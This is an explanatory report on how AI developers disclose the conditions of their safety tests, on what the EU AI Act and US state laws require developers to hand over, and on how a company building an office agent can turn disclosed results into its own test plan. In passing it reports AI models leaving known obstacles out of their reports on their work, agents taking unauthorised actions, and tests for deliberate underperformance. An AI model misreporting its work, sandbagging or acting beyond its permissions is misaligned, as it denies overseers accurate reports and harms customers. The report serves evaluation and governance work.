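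Some of the warnings were not in the card when OpenAI published it on 3 September 2026. The company expanded its discussion of the limits six days later, and on 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench because it had misconfigured the test. Anthropic made a similar correction six days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, changing the description of one test from "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget". A provider that had compared its own budget with the original figure would have drawn the wrong conclusion. Both companies list their changes at the front of the card, so a provider that records the date of the version it used can later check whether anything relevant has changed.

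A new model comes with a new card, and some results get worse. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. In passages quoted by thezvi, OpenAI reports that both performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. This matters to the office-agent company because its customers may see only the final report from a six-hour run.

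### What other developers disclose

Anthropic ran its agentic safety tests of Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, its coding agent, and in settings where the model operates a computer. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), the tests left out the safeguards that Anthropic adds in production. Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models tested and helped with harmless and dual-use security work at the highest rate. A system provider therefore has reason to find out which of Anthropic's production safeguards will cover its product and to add its own where they don't.

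Anthropic also tested how well a "helpful-only" variant of the model, with reduced safety training, could plan and run a covert influence campaign. The result measures capability and does not predict what the released model will agree to do. The company also discloses that it has temporarily set a wider safety margin against jailbreaks while it works to reduce false positives, the harmless requests that its classifiers block by mistake. A provider that sells a security tool should test how often the classifiers block its own users' harmless requests.

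Google splits the information on Gemini 4 Argon between a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety report, according to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*. The limitations listed in the card are those of frontier models in general, such as hallucinations, along with occasional slowdowns and timeouts. The card also states that results from Google's red team, which tries to make the model misbehave, "satisfied required launch thresholds". Customers who don't know the thresholds learn from this only that Google was willing to release the model.

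The longer document, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), has separate parts on general elicitation, elicitation for cybersecurity and elicitation for harmful manipulation. Another part covers whether the model recognised tests and whether it deliberately underperformed in those on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A provider looking for the conditions of a test is therefore better off starting with this report. But thezvi, who regularly reviews such documents, often found no way to tell what the report's scores meant, and complains that Google changed which older models it compared Argon with so that Argon always came out ahead. This is one reader's judgement, but a small company is unlikely to find the report's 217 pages any clearer.

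Google's cards address system providers directly. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card explains how "downstream providers" can get access, points them to the terms of use and says that the model requires no particular hardware or software. Details of the test methods are on a separate page. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) says the company hopes that more information about training data, distribution and intended uses will help developers build more robust and responsible products. This information is useful, but it doesn't tell providers how closely a test resembles their products.

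Separate cards for variants of a model can help. In 2025, Fortune reported that Google planned a more complete safety report only "once per model family". An AI governance expert worried that Google might stop publishing separate results for versions fine-tuned for work such as coding, which can behave very differently from the original model. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* now lists separate cards for some variants, such as Gemini 2.5 Computer Use and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer. These short cards address only part of the expert's concern because they are not full safety reports.

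Customers can use xAI's Grok 4.20 as a single agent or as several agents working together. In one of the clearest statements of scope, the *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) states that xAI ran its evaluations in single-agent mode unless otherwise noted. A provider that plans to use the multi-agent mode therefore knows that most of the results describe a different configuration.

If the developer publishes a model's weights, the system provider can run the model itself and has to choose even more of the configuration. The Hugging Face page for Google DeepMind's open-weight *Gemma 4 31B* includes commands for running it with different software. One limits answers to 512 tokens and sets the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to 0.5. Anyone who copies it has set an inference budget, perhaps without realising it. A provider that runs the model on its own computers also has no filter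 from the developer between the model and users unless it installs one.

Some earlier cards for open-weight models gave very little detail. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy organisation, discusses Meta's card for Llama 4 in *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of its comparison of AI companies. Meta wrote that it had evaluated the model's ability to automate cyberattacks and exploit vulnerabilities, but gave no numbers and few details. A company that downloaded Llama 4 could learn from this only that Meta had considered the risk.

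Attempt counts also used to vary within a single company's reports. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes one company that counted a hacking task as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded, but often allowed only one attempt in tests of self-improvement. For multiple-choice questions on biological risks, the company used the most common of 32 answers. Each rule may suit its own test, but readers can't compare the scores unless they know which rule produced each one. Three other companies in the comparison had reported no tests.

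The table below gives an example of each kind of information a provider needs, without grading any card as a whole:

| What the provider needs to know | Example from a card |
|---|---|
| Scaffold and tools | Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent in Claude Code and in computer-use settings |
| Number of agents | xAI tested Grok 4.20 as a single agent unless stated |
| Token limit | Anthropic gave Opus 4.8 an unlimited token budget in one test |
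| Number of attempts | OpenAI gives Astra's results against prompt injection for one, ten and 15 attempts |
| Safeguards | OpenAI tested Astra's resistance to jailbreaks without production safeguards |
| Elicitation effort | OpenAI repeatedly revised the message-board test to provoke bad behaviour |
| Conclusions not supported | OpenAI warns that no observed failures does not mean Astra will respect every restriction |
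| Configurations not tested | OpenAI did not measure communication between one user's agents in the same Codex harness |
| Information for system providers | Google DeepMind gives the means of access and terms of use for Gemini 3.7 Flash |

Each kind of information therefore already appears in at least one developer's card, and developers could do much better by borrowing from each other. A more systematic audit of older reports reached the same conclusion.

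### Three reports graded against STREAM

Reed and colleagues graded the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, published in spring 2025, against the STREAM standard for chemical and biological tests. For most tests, two of the three authors separately decided whether the report met each criterion fully, partly or not at all, and recorded their reasons. All three then discussed the grades and settled a few remaining disagreements by majority vote. They sent the grades to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalizing them.

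OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. Anthropic's report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's at most 5 of 19. The number of applicable criteria varies because some apply only to certain kinds of test, such as those with human graders.

The three companies do better when the best reporting on each criterion from any of them is combined. Together they at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria and fully met eight. Their strengths differed even on the same test. On a virology test, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no scores for human experts, while the other two gave the experts' scores but no intervals.

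Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it was better than those models but not how it compared with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three tests and plausibly level with them on the other three. This comparison needs care, because the experts answered a harder version of the virology test than the model did.

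None of the three reports met the remaining seven criteria, which include a sample question, full details of elicitation, and a statement of what evidence would overturn the developer's conclusion. Reed and colleagues point to a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons in Anthropic's report. Without a sample, readers couldn't tell whether the questions asked for facts anyone could look up or detailed planning.

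These figures probably make the industry look better than it was in 2025. Reed and colleagues chose some of the most detailed reports of the time, and some other companies had published no report on their main model or had included too little on these risks to grade. But the companies wrote their reports before STREAM existed, so they could not have used it as a checklist. The study does not cover agents or office work, and its grades do not apply to the 2026 cards. It also depends on judgement, and Tegan McCaslin, who co-wrote it, had led the work on STREAM.

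### What do the wider audits count?

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) assessed companies as a whole, giving 13 developers one point for each of 100 indicators they satisfied. The average score fell from 58 the year before to 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Some of the fall may be due to new indicators and the addition of several companies that had not been assessed before, rather than to companies becoming more secretive.

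Developers earn many of the index's points by disclosing information that a system provider would not use to match a test to its product, such as the source of the training data or the amount of computation used in training. A developer could raise its total considerably without stating how many attempts a model got in any test. The index is therefore better evidence of a company's general openness than of the usefulness of its test reports. A provider choosing between developers might still prefer an open one, hoping it will answer questions.

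For Evaluation Cards, Reuel and colleagues collected individual results on a much larger scale, with 101,843 results from many sources covering 5,816 models. The inference platform, meaning the service or software that ran the model, is unknown for about 99% of runs in the database built on the Every Eval Ever format. The platform can affect the result, so it could explain some otherwise puzzling differences between scores.

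But an empty field in a public database is weak evidence that a developer withheld something. A developer might run a test on its own service and say so in a footnote to its card. If a leaderboard then copied only the score, and a program converted the leaderboard into database records, the platform field would be empty even though the developer had disclosed the platform. Independent testers also run many public benchmarks, so the model's developer may have had nothing to do with the missing entry. The 99% figure does show that anyone relying on the database will almost never find this condition there.

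A gap in a developer's own card is stronger evidence, because the developer chose the test conditions, or at least had access to them, and decided what to publish. The reader should still check the linked documents first. Google, for example, describes its test methods on a separate page, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) refers readers to a technical report for more details. If the linked documents don't give the condition either, the office-agent company can reasonably conclude that the developer has not published it and ask for that specific condition.

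An older study, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face to see whether developers had filled them in. Developers filled in the section on training most often, and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. Most models with many downloads had a card, but the cards varied greatly in how informative they were. Counting filled sections does not measure their quality, so a filled section could still be useless to a reader.

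Liang and colleagues also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor ones or none. Downloads of those models then tended to rise, though the researchers call this a moderate correlation. If the cards caused the rise, developers have a commercial reason to write better ones. The study covers Hugging Face, which hosts work by hobbyists and university groups as well as large companies, so it is mainly useful as history and can't be used to grade a frontier developer's card.

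### A card that adopters can act on

OpenAI published a very different kind of card in November 2026, for a classifier that estimates whether an image is child sexual abuse material. Organisations already compare uploads with digital fingerprints of known images. A classifier is meant to catch new images, for which no fingerprint exists. In *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) praise the card because other providers of such classifiers have published almost nothing about how well theirs work. Margaret Mitchell, who led the original proposal for model cards, is a co-author.

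The card describes the classifier's intended use, its categories and its data, and reports precision and recall in detail. Precision is the share of flagged images that are abuse material, and recall is the share of abuse material that the classifier flags. An organisation can use these figures to set the threshold for flagging and to decide when a person should review an image.

OpenAI also reported results by estimated age, race and sex. The main signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. If an organisation's images resemble the test set, the classifier would miss about 387 of every 1,000 abuse images tagged as showing Black children, and between 97 and 155 of every 1,000 for the other groups. The organisation could lower the threshold or send more borderline images to reviewers, but either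 change would produce more false alarms. As Rodriguez and colleagues point out, nobody can tell whether other classifiers do any better, so the gap is not a reason to switch to a competitor that has published nothing.

A card like this is easier to write for a classifier than for a general-purpose model because a classifier does one task, and the developer and its customers want to know the same thing about it. The most important setting a customer changes is the threshold. Once the developer has a score for every test image, it can calculate precision and recall at any threshold without running the classifier again. But if the office-agent company adds a browser or doubles the token limit, someone has to run the agent again to measure the effect.

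The customer still has some work to do, because precision depends on how common abuse material is among the images it checks. If *π* is that share, *r* is the recall and *f* is the share of harmless images flagged by mistake, then

precision = *rπ* / [*rπ* + *f*(1 − *π*)].

Suppose a hypothetical classifier detects 85% of abuse images and wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless images. If investigators used it on seized files where one image in 100 is abuse material, about 90% of its flags would be correct. On a photo-sharing site where one image in 10,000 is abuse material, only about 8% of its flags would be correct. The same classifier could therefore sort the investigators' files well but need human review of every flag on the photo site. Each organisation can estimate how many flags would be correct from the developer's figures and its own estimate of how common abuse material is, provided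 that its images are otherwise similar to those in the test.

Rodriguez and colleagues had called for cards of this kind before OpenAI published one, so their approval is unsurprising. They do not yet report any organisation changing its practice because of the card. They praise the disclosure itself, and they expect OpenAI to investigate the racial gap and show improvement. The office-agent company could reasonably ask the supplier of a mail-sorting filter for similar figures. But there is no comparable formula for converting the developer's error rate into the company's own for an agent that reads the mail and then acts on it.

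## What does the law require developers to hand over?

In the European Union, a developer must give the office-agent company enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. But the minimum information the law lists does not include test results, and the fullest account of a frontier developer's tests goes to a regulator. In the United States, state laws on frontier models mostly require developers to publish information, without giving system providers special rights.

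### Two sets of documents

The EU's AI Act covers any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the developer is based. *Art. 53 AI Act Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* requires the developer to prepare two sets of documents for different readers.

Article 53(1)(a) requires the developer to write technical documentation for the authorities. It must describe how the developer tested the model and include "the results of its evaluation". National authorities can ask for it, and so can the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

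Under Article 53(1)(b), the developer must prepare separate information for companies that intend to build the model into their own systems. This information must give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, enable them to comply with their own duties under the Act, and include at least the items in Annex XII. The developer may still protect its trade secrets. The European Commission says in its published answers to common questions that developers must make this documentation available without waiting for a system provider to ask.

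The phrase "results of its evaluation" does not appear in Article 53(1)(b), and the annex has no equivalent. The European Commission's *Annex XII* has eleven items, which cover:

- the tasks the model is for, the kinds of system it can go into and the acceptable use policy
- the release date, distribution methods and licence
- the architecture, number of parameters, and format and maximum size of inputs and outputs
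- the software versions and tools needed for integration, and how the model can interact with outside hardware or software
- the type and origin of the data used for training, testing and validation, and how the developer curated it

The last item comes closest to evaluation, but it concerns the data rather than the results, so a developer could describe every dataset it tested the model on without giving any scores.

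Companies that build on some open-source models have no right to this information. Article 53(2) exempts developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and usage information, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so companies that build on these older models may have to wait for the information.

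### What the documentation form contains

Developers can use a voluntary code to show that they comply with these duties. Independent experts drafted *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which the European Commission published in July 2025. Its Transparency chapter includes the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, with a set of boxes beside each row that show whether the entry is for the AI Office, national authorities or system providers. For the office-agent company, the form works out like this:

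| Part of the form | What the system provider receives | What the developer documents only for authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Names of the developer and model, release dates, any earlier model it was built on | Evidence that a copy is authentic |
| Architecture and size | A description of about 20 words; the number of parameters as a range | Main design choices; the exact number of parameters |
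| Inputs and outputs | Types and maximum sizes | Nothing more |
| Distribution and licence | Ways to obtain the model, type of licence, any extra assets the developer has released | The licence itself; level of access through each channel |
| Use | Acceptable use policy, intended or prohibited uses, types of system the model suits or doesn't suit | Nothing more |
| Integration | Technical means, required hardware and software | Nothing more |
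| Data | Type, origin and curation | Amount, scope, how the developer obtained it, checks for bias and unsuitable sources |
| Training | Nothing | Methods, reasons for design choices, duration, computation |
| Energy and inference | Nothing | Energy used in training; computation used for inference on a benchmark task |

The form has no row for evaluation results, even in the information meant for the authorities. Developers of the most advanced models report their results under another chapter of the Code. Other developers must still document theirs under Article 53(1)(a).

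The row on types of system is probably the most useful to the office-agent company. The developer can describe suitable or unsuitable systems in up to 300 words, and the form's examples include autonomous systems and decision support. If the developer listed "autonomous systems", the company would learn that the developer expects products like its own, but not whether the developer had ever run the model for six hours with a browser.

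The row on extra assets could occasionally provide more, because its examples include evaluation code. An engineer could read a test's token limit, tools and scoring rule from that code. But the row only lists assets that the developer has already chosen to release alongside the model.

In the row on inference, the developer reports how many arithmetic operations the model needs for a standard job, such as generating 100,000 tokens. According to a footnote, the purpose is to estimate energy use. If the office-agent company received this number, it could estimate how much computation a long run would take. It still wouldn't know the inference budget that system providers need, which is how many tokens or attempts the developer had allowed in any test.

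The form also recommends lengths for the longer written answers. The recommended lengths for answers meant for system providers add up to about 1,100 words. An engineer could connect the model to a product with that much information, but would learn far more about the model's behaviour from the developers' public cards.

### What a system provider can request

Besides completing the form, developers that sign the Transparency chapter commit under Measure 1.2 to publish contact details that system providers can use to request information. They must supply additional information that a system provider needs to understand the capabilities and limitations "relevant for its integration" into the product and to comply with the Act. They must answer within a reasonable time, and no later than 14 days after receiving the request except in exceptional circumstances.

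This is the most useful provision in the Code for the office-agent company. Suppose a developer has published a rate of unauthorised transactions without the number of attempts per task. The company could ask for that number and explain that its product runs ten copies of the model. The developer would find this much harder to refuse than a request for every log from every test, because it already knows the number, and the number bears directly on integration and is hard to defend as a trade secret.

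Measure 1.2 leaves a developer some room to resist because it joins its two purposes with "and". The developer could claim that the information must help the company both to understand the model and to meet a legal duty. That would be a narrow reading of a sentence meant to inform system providers, but it could matter to a company that has few duties under the Act. A company that sells software for a high-risk use, such as screening job applicants, has a stronger case because it will have to document its own product in detail, although the rules requiring this have been postponed until 2 December 2027.

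The company may also be unable to share what it learns. The chapter's introductory note says that recipients of information in the form must respect its confidentiality, including any trade secrets. If a customer asked why the office agent needs approval for payments, the company might have to answer from its own tests or the public card.

The 14-day limit applies only to developers that have signed the Code's Transparency chapter. The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral AI, but not Meta. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and must show in another way that it meets the transparency duties. A company that wants to use Grok's multi-agent mode can still demand the information that Article 53(1)(b) guarantees, but it cannot hold xAI to the 14-day limit.

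### The fuller account goes to the AI Office

The Act imposes further duties on developers of models with systemic risk, which is risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities and could have a large effect across the EU. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps. The Safety and Security chapter covers these models, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces it in full. The chapter's chairs wrote it assuming that only about 5 to 15 developers would have to follow its rules.

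The chapter applies to models, not to the systems other companies build. But it says a developer's risk assessment should include, as far as reasonably foreseeable, the system's architecture, other software around the model and the computing resources available at inference time. Goemans and colleagues later made a similar argument about non-model gains.

Its rules on elicitation turn that principle into a practical demand. Developers must use state-of-the-art techniques to avoid underestimating the model and to reduce the risk of deliberate underperformance, for example by adapting the inference budget, scaffold and tools. At a minimum, they must match two things:

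- what the people who might misuse the model could get out of it in the scenario under study
- the model's expected context of use, with equivalent scaffolds or tools

To work out the expected context, the developer looks at systems planned for the model and at systems that already use similar models, if it knows about them and can't rule out a similar use. The office-agent company could therefore help itself by describing its product to the developer, which would then have a reason to include a browser and long runs in its next round of tests.

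These tests concern only systemic risks, so they don't cover errors such as a wrongly paid invoice. The chapter lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and developers must also look for other, similarly serious risks.

The results go into a Model Report, which the developer gives to the AI Office by the time it releases the model, or up to 15 business days later if it first sends an interim report. The report contains much of what a scoped evaluation statement would contain:

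| Information about the tests | Documentation form, for system providers | Model Report, for the AI Office | Published summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results | No row | All results relevant to understanding systemic risks | High-level description |
| Tasks and scoring | No row | Required | Not specifically required |
| Elicitation | No row | Required | Not specifically required |
| Sample inputs and outputs | No row | At least five random samples from each relevant test | Not specifically required |
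| Assumptions about products | Types of suitable or unsuitable system | Assumptions and uncertainties about use and integration | Not specifically required |
| When the conclusion stops holding | No row | Foreseeable conditions that would undermine it | Not specifically required |

The developer must update the Model Report if it has reason to think that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. The chapter's examples include material changes in the model's capabilities, through additional tools or more inference computation, and in the systems that use the model. For its most capable models, the developer generally sends an update at least every six months.

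The chapter gives system providers no right to read the Model Report. The developer publishes a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken its safeguards. The chapter encourages developers to cooperate with system providers and mentions agreements to share relevant information. A large customer may be able to negotiate such an agreement, but a company with four engineers probably can't.

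### Does the general duty already cover test conditions?

A system provider can argue that Article 53(1)(b) already entitles it to know the conditions and limits of the developer's tests. Annex XII sets only a minimum, and the duty to give a good understanding of capabilities and limitations is a separate requirement. Annex XII items such as the licence and input formats are not enough to understand an agent's limitations. The Transparency chapter supports this reading because it recognises that developers may have to consider technological developments to keep their information fit for its purpose. Agents that work for hours with a customer's files are one such development. For a frontier model, the developer has also already written down most of the information for the AI Office, so it has little reason to object to the work involved.

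Developers can reasonably point out that the legislators included "results of its evaluation" in the duty towards authorities but left it out of the duty towards system providers, presumably on purpose. When the European Commission explains how the Act keeps system providers informed, it lists intended tasks and use policies, technical specifications, integration requirements and information about data, a shorter version of the list in Annex XII. A developer that fills in the Commission's own form has little reason to add a row for evaluation results when the form doesn't include one.

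The system provider has the better argument on the text, because the words "at a minimum" and the separate duty to give a good understanding would add nothing if the eleven items were always enough. But a developer might satisfy that duty without handing over complete results, by clearly describing known limitations or pointing to a detailed system card. Without a request, the developer will probably provide what its own reading requires, because staff tend to fill in the form they have.

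Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the question authoritatively. Until it does, the office-agent company should treat the form as a starting point and use Measure 1.2 to ask for the specific conditions it is missing.

### When does a system provider become a model provider?

A company that modifies a model may have to produce documentation itself under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that this applies only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

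Many developers don't publish that figure. OpenAI didn't for GPT-4, for example. If the company can't be expected to know or estimate it, the threshold is instead a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below either threshold. A common rule of thumb puts training computation at

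6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens.

If the office-agent company fine-tuned a model with 30 billion parameters on 100 million tokens of clerical work, it would use about 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP. The lower substitute threshold is about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 1,850 times as much, so the company would remain a system provider, with the duties that apply to its product.

A browser, a set of instructions or ten parallel copies adds no training computation, so a scaffold could turn most of a model's failures into successes without bringing the scaffold's maker any closer to the threshold. The guidelines treat the computation test as indicative, so a regulator could in principle look at the change in capabilities directly. But the rule concerns changes to the model, and a scaffold doesn't change the model. Under the Act, therefore, no gain from software around the model, however large,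 makes the system provider responsible for documenting the model.

A company that crosses the threshold must document its modification, including the new training data, but need not describe the whole model again. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) adds that the threshold applies only to companies other than the original developer. When the original developer fine-tunes its own model for coding, for example, the result counts as part of the same model's life cycle, and the developer must keep the existing documentation up to date.

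A company can also become a model provider without doing any computation, if it builds a model into a product and sells it in the EU when the developer has explicitly excluded use there. It would then need documentation about the model's training and testing that it may be unable to get. The office-agent company should check the licence for such an exclusion before it sells to its first European customer.

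### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on developers took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only a year later. During that year, the AI Office worked informally with developers that had signed the Code and treated them as acting in good faith even if they had not yet met every commitment. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrections and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Under Article 101 of the Act, a fine can reach €15 million or 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

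The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mondaq reports that one set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and that the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

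Neither set of August requests, as Mondaq describes them, covered the information developers owe to system providers. The AI Office had held its powers for less than a month, so it is too early to conclude that it doesn't care about this information. But a developer deciding how much to put in its documentation has so far seen no sign that a thin version will get it into trouble.

Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a channel through which a company that builds on another developer's model can complain to the Commission about suspected breaches of Articles 53 to 55. The general complaints tool does not cover these articles, so the office-agent company would have to use this channel. Its complaint would be strongest if it had first made a specific request and kept a record of the developer's refusal. The company might still hesitate to report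 a supplier that it can't easily replace.

The AI Office supervises the developer's model, while national authorities supervise most products that other companies build on it. A national authority checking a high-risk product can ask the AI Office to obtain entries from the developer's form that the product's maker never received. The authority could therefore know more about the model than the maker does.

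Corrective orders may be a bigger risk than fines for companies that depend on a model. Edwin Weijdema, an executive at the software company Veeam, told Help Net Security that he expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, and that an order to stop using a system until someone proves compliance could do more harm than a fine. If his forecast is right, a product that can run on only one model is exposed to the developer's legal problems as well as its technical ones.

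### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The report must state the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Developers can publish this information in a model card or system card.

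SB 53 requires large developers to publish at least a summary of their test results, which Annex XII does not. These results concern catastrophic risk, which the law defines by harms such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Developers do not have to publish the token limit, scaffold or number of attempts behind each result. System providers can read the report as members of the public, but the law gives them no right to ask for more.

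New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, was amended in 2026 and now closely follows California's approach. It too places duties on large developers for the benefit of the state and the public, and system providers benefit mainly by reading what those developers publish.

As originally passed, Colorado's 2024 AI law, SB 24-205, instead required the developer of a high-risk AI system to give documentation to the companies that deploy the system or develop it further. The documentation had to cover the system's known limitations and how the developer had evaluated its performance and its safeguards against discrimination before release. The law concerned systems that play a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing, so it probably would not have covered an agent that only files mail and pays invoices. Legislators have since postponed the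 law and revisited its terms, so a company with customers in Colorado should check the text now in force.

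## How can a system provider turn the statement into a test plan?

Suppose the office-agent company asks its developer for test conditions, and the developer replies with the specimen statement, in which the model took unauthorised actions in 3% of 200 clerical tasks. The company can turn that reply into a test plan in six steps, which are a suggestion and not part of any standard:

1. List the deployed configuration under the same headings as the statement.
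2. Compare it with the tested configuration, field by field.
3. Sort each difference into "result carries over", "result is a starting point" or "no evidence".
4. Reproduce the developer's test, to check the set-up.
5. Change one factor at a time.
6. Test the whole product.

### Comparing the two configurations

The list should describe the most capable version of the product that a customer can switch on, because some customer will. Staufer and colleagues followed the same rule when they documented platforms on which customers build their own agents. The office agent may use up to 2 million tokens per attempt, makes ten attempts at each job and has web access. Its comparison with the specimen looks like this:

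| Field | Developer's test | Office agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Example-1, build of 4 May 2026 | The same build | Result carries over |
| Safeguards | Trained refusals on, message filters off, no human approval | Trained refusals on, message filters on, no human approval | Starting point |
| Scaffold | Developer's loop with shell and file tools | Company's own loop with the same tools | Starting point |
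| Token limit | 200,000 | 2 million | Starting point |
| Attempts | One | Ten in parallel | Starting point |
| Web and email | Neither | Both | No evidence |
| Hidden instructions | Not tested | Possible in any web page or message | No evidence |
| Tasks | Invented clerical tasks | Customers' files, invoices and mail | Starting point for file work; no evidence for mail |

A result carries over when the setting is the same or differs in a way that can't plausibly matter, such as the name of the folder the agent works in. It is a starting point when both configurations have the feature but in different amounts or versions. If the product has something the test lacked, the company has no evidence about it. The 3% carries over only if every field does, so a single "no evidence" makes it the wrong figure for the product.

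Some differences between the developer's test and the product matter less for a claim about capability than for a misbehaviour rate. If the developer had tried hard to get the model to do a dangerous task with a budget of 2 million tokens and failed, the finding would usually extend to a product with a budget of 200,000, because a smaller budget rarely makes a model more capable. A misbehaviour rate measured with the larger budget can't be assumed to hold for the smaller one, because an agent running short of tokens might skip a check it would otherwise have made.

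Nine of the 30 products in Staufer and colleagues' index let customers choose between models from different developers. A company that offers this choice needs a separate comparison for each model, because the same scaffold can affect two models differently.

### Reproducing the developer's test

The company should begin by repeating the developer's test as closely as it can, with the same build, file tools, token limit and single attempt. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model may fail a test because the task is ambiguous or the harness is broken, not because it lacks ability. For example, the company's software might discard the model's reasoning between requests, a fault that lowered GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by dozens of points. Repeating the developer's test could reveal this fault before the company blames the model or the browser.

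*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites 2023 research that found a significant gap between claimed performance and performance in independent deployments. The models in that research are old by now, but checking a developer's figures takes little work compared with building a product on a wrong one.

The two results will not match exactly. If the true rate is 3%, a repeat with 200 runs will find between 2 and 11 unauthorised actions about 97% of the time, so a count of 9 would not suggest a fault. More common outcomes make a better check. In the specimen, 31 of the 200 attempts ran out of tokens, and a faithful repeat should have roughly 21 to 41 such attempts. If the company counts 90 instead, its scaffold is probably wasting tokens.

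The company needs the tasks to repeat the test, but developers may not want to publish them all because published tasks can leak into the training data of later models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* suggests publishing some of the prompts and keeping the rest hidden. If the developer published 40 of the 200 tasks, the company would have too few to measure a 3% rate well, but enough to check whether the scaffold works. If the developer offers only one sample task, the company can write similar ones, although any difference in results could then come from the tasks as well as the set-up.

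### Changing one factor at a time

Once its results roughly agree with the developer's, the company changes one factor and leaves the rest alone. If it changed everything at once and the rate rose from 3% to 12%, it would know that the product had a problem but not what to fix.

The token limit is the easiest factor to study, because one set of runs can cover all the smaller limits too. The company sets the limit at 2 million, does not tell the model about it, and records how many tokens each run had used when it first took an unauthorised action. For 400 runs in a mock office without web access, the invented results might be:

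| Tokens used | Runs still going | Runs with an unauthorised action so far | Share of all 400 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 62 | 12 | 3.0% |
| 500,000 | 30 | 17 | 4.3% |
| 1 million | 14 | 20 | 5.0% |
| 2 million | 6 | 21 | 5.3% |

The share levels off, growing by a quarter of a percentage point from 1 million to 2 million tokens. That is about 0.8 points per tenfold increase in tokens, which McFadyen and colleagues would call weak growth if it were a test score. The company might conclude that a larger budget will never raise the rate much above 5%.

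That would be a mistake. The curve flattens mainly because jobs finish. Of the 62 runs still going at 200,000 tokens, nine took their first unauthorised action later, or about 15% (95% interval roughly 8% to 25%). A customer who gives the agent mostly long jobs should expect a rate well above 5%, and the company should add more long jobs to the test before it relies on the curve.

This method works only if the scaffold behaves the same way under every token limit. If it warns the model when tokens are running low, the company has to test each limit separately, for example 200,000, 500,000, 1 million and 2 million tokens.

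To test repeated attempts, the company runs ten copies of the model on each task and counts the tasks on which at least one copy goes wrong. It has to measure this count because the developer's failure rate per attempt is consistent with a wide range of counts. The copies should share folders and memory as they will in the product.

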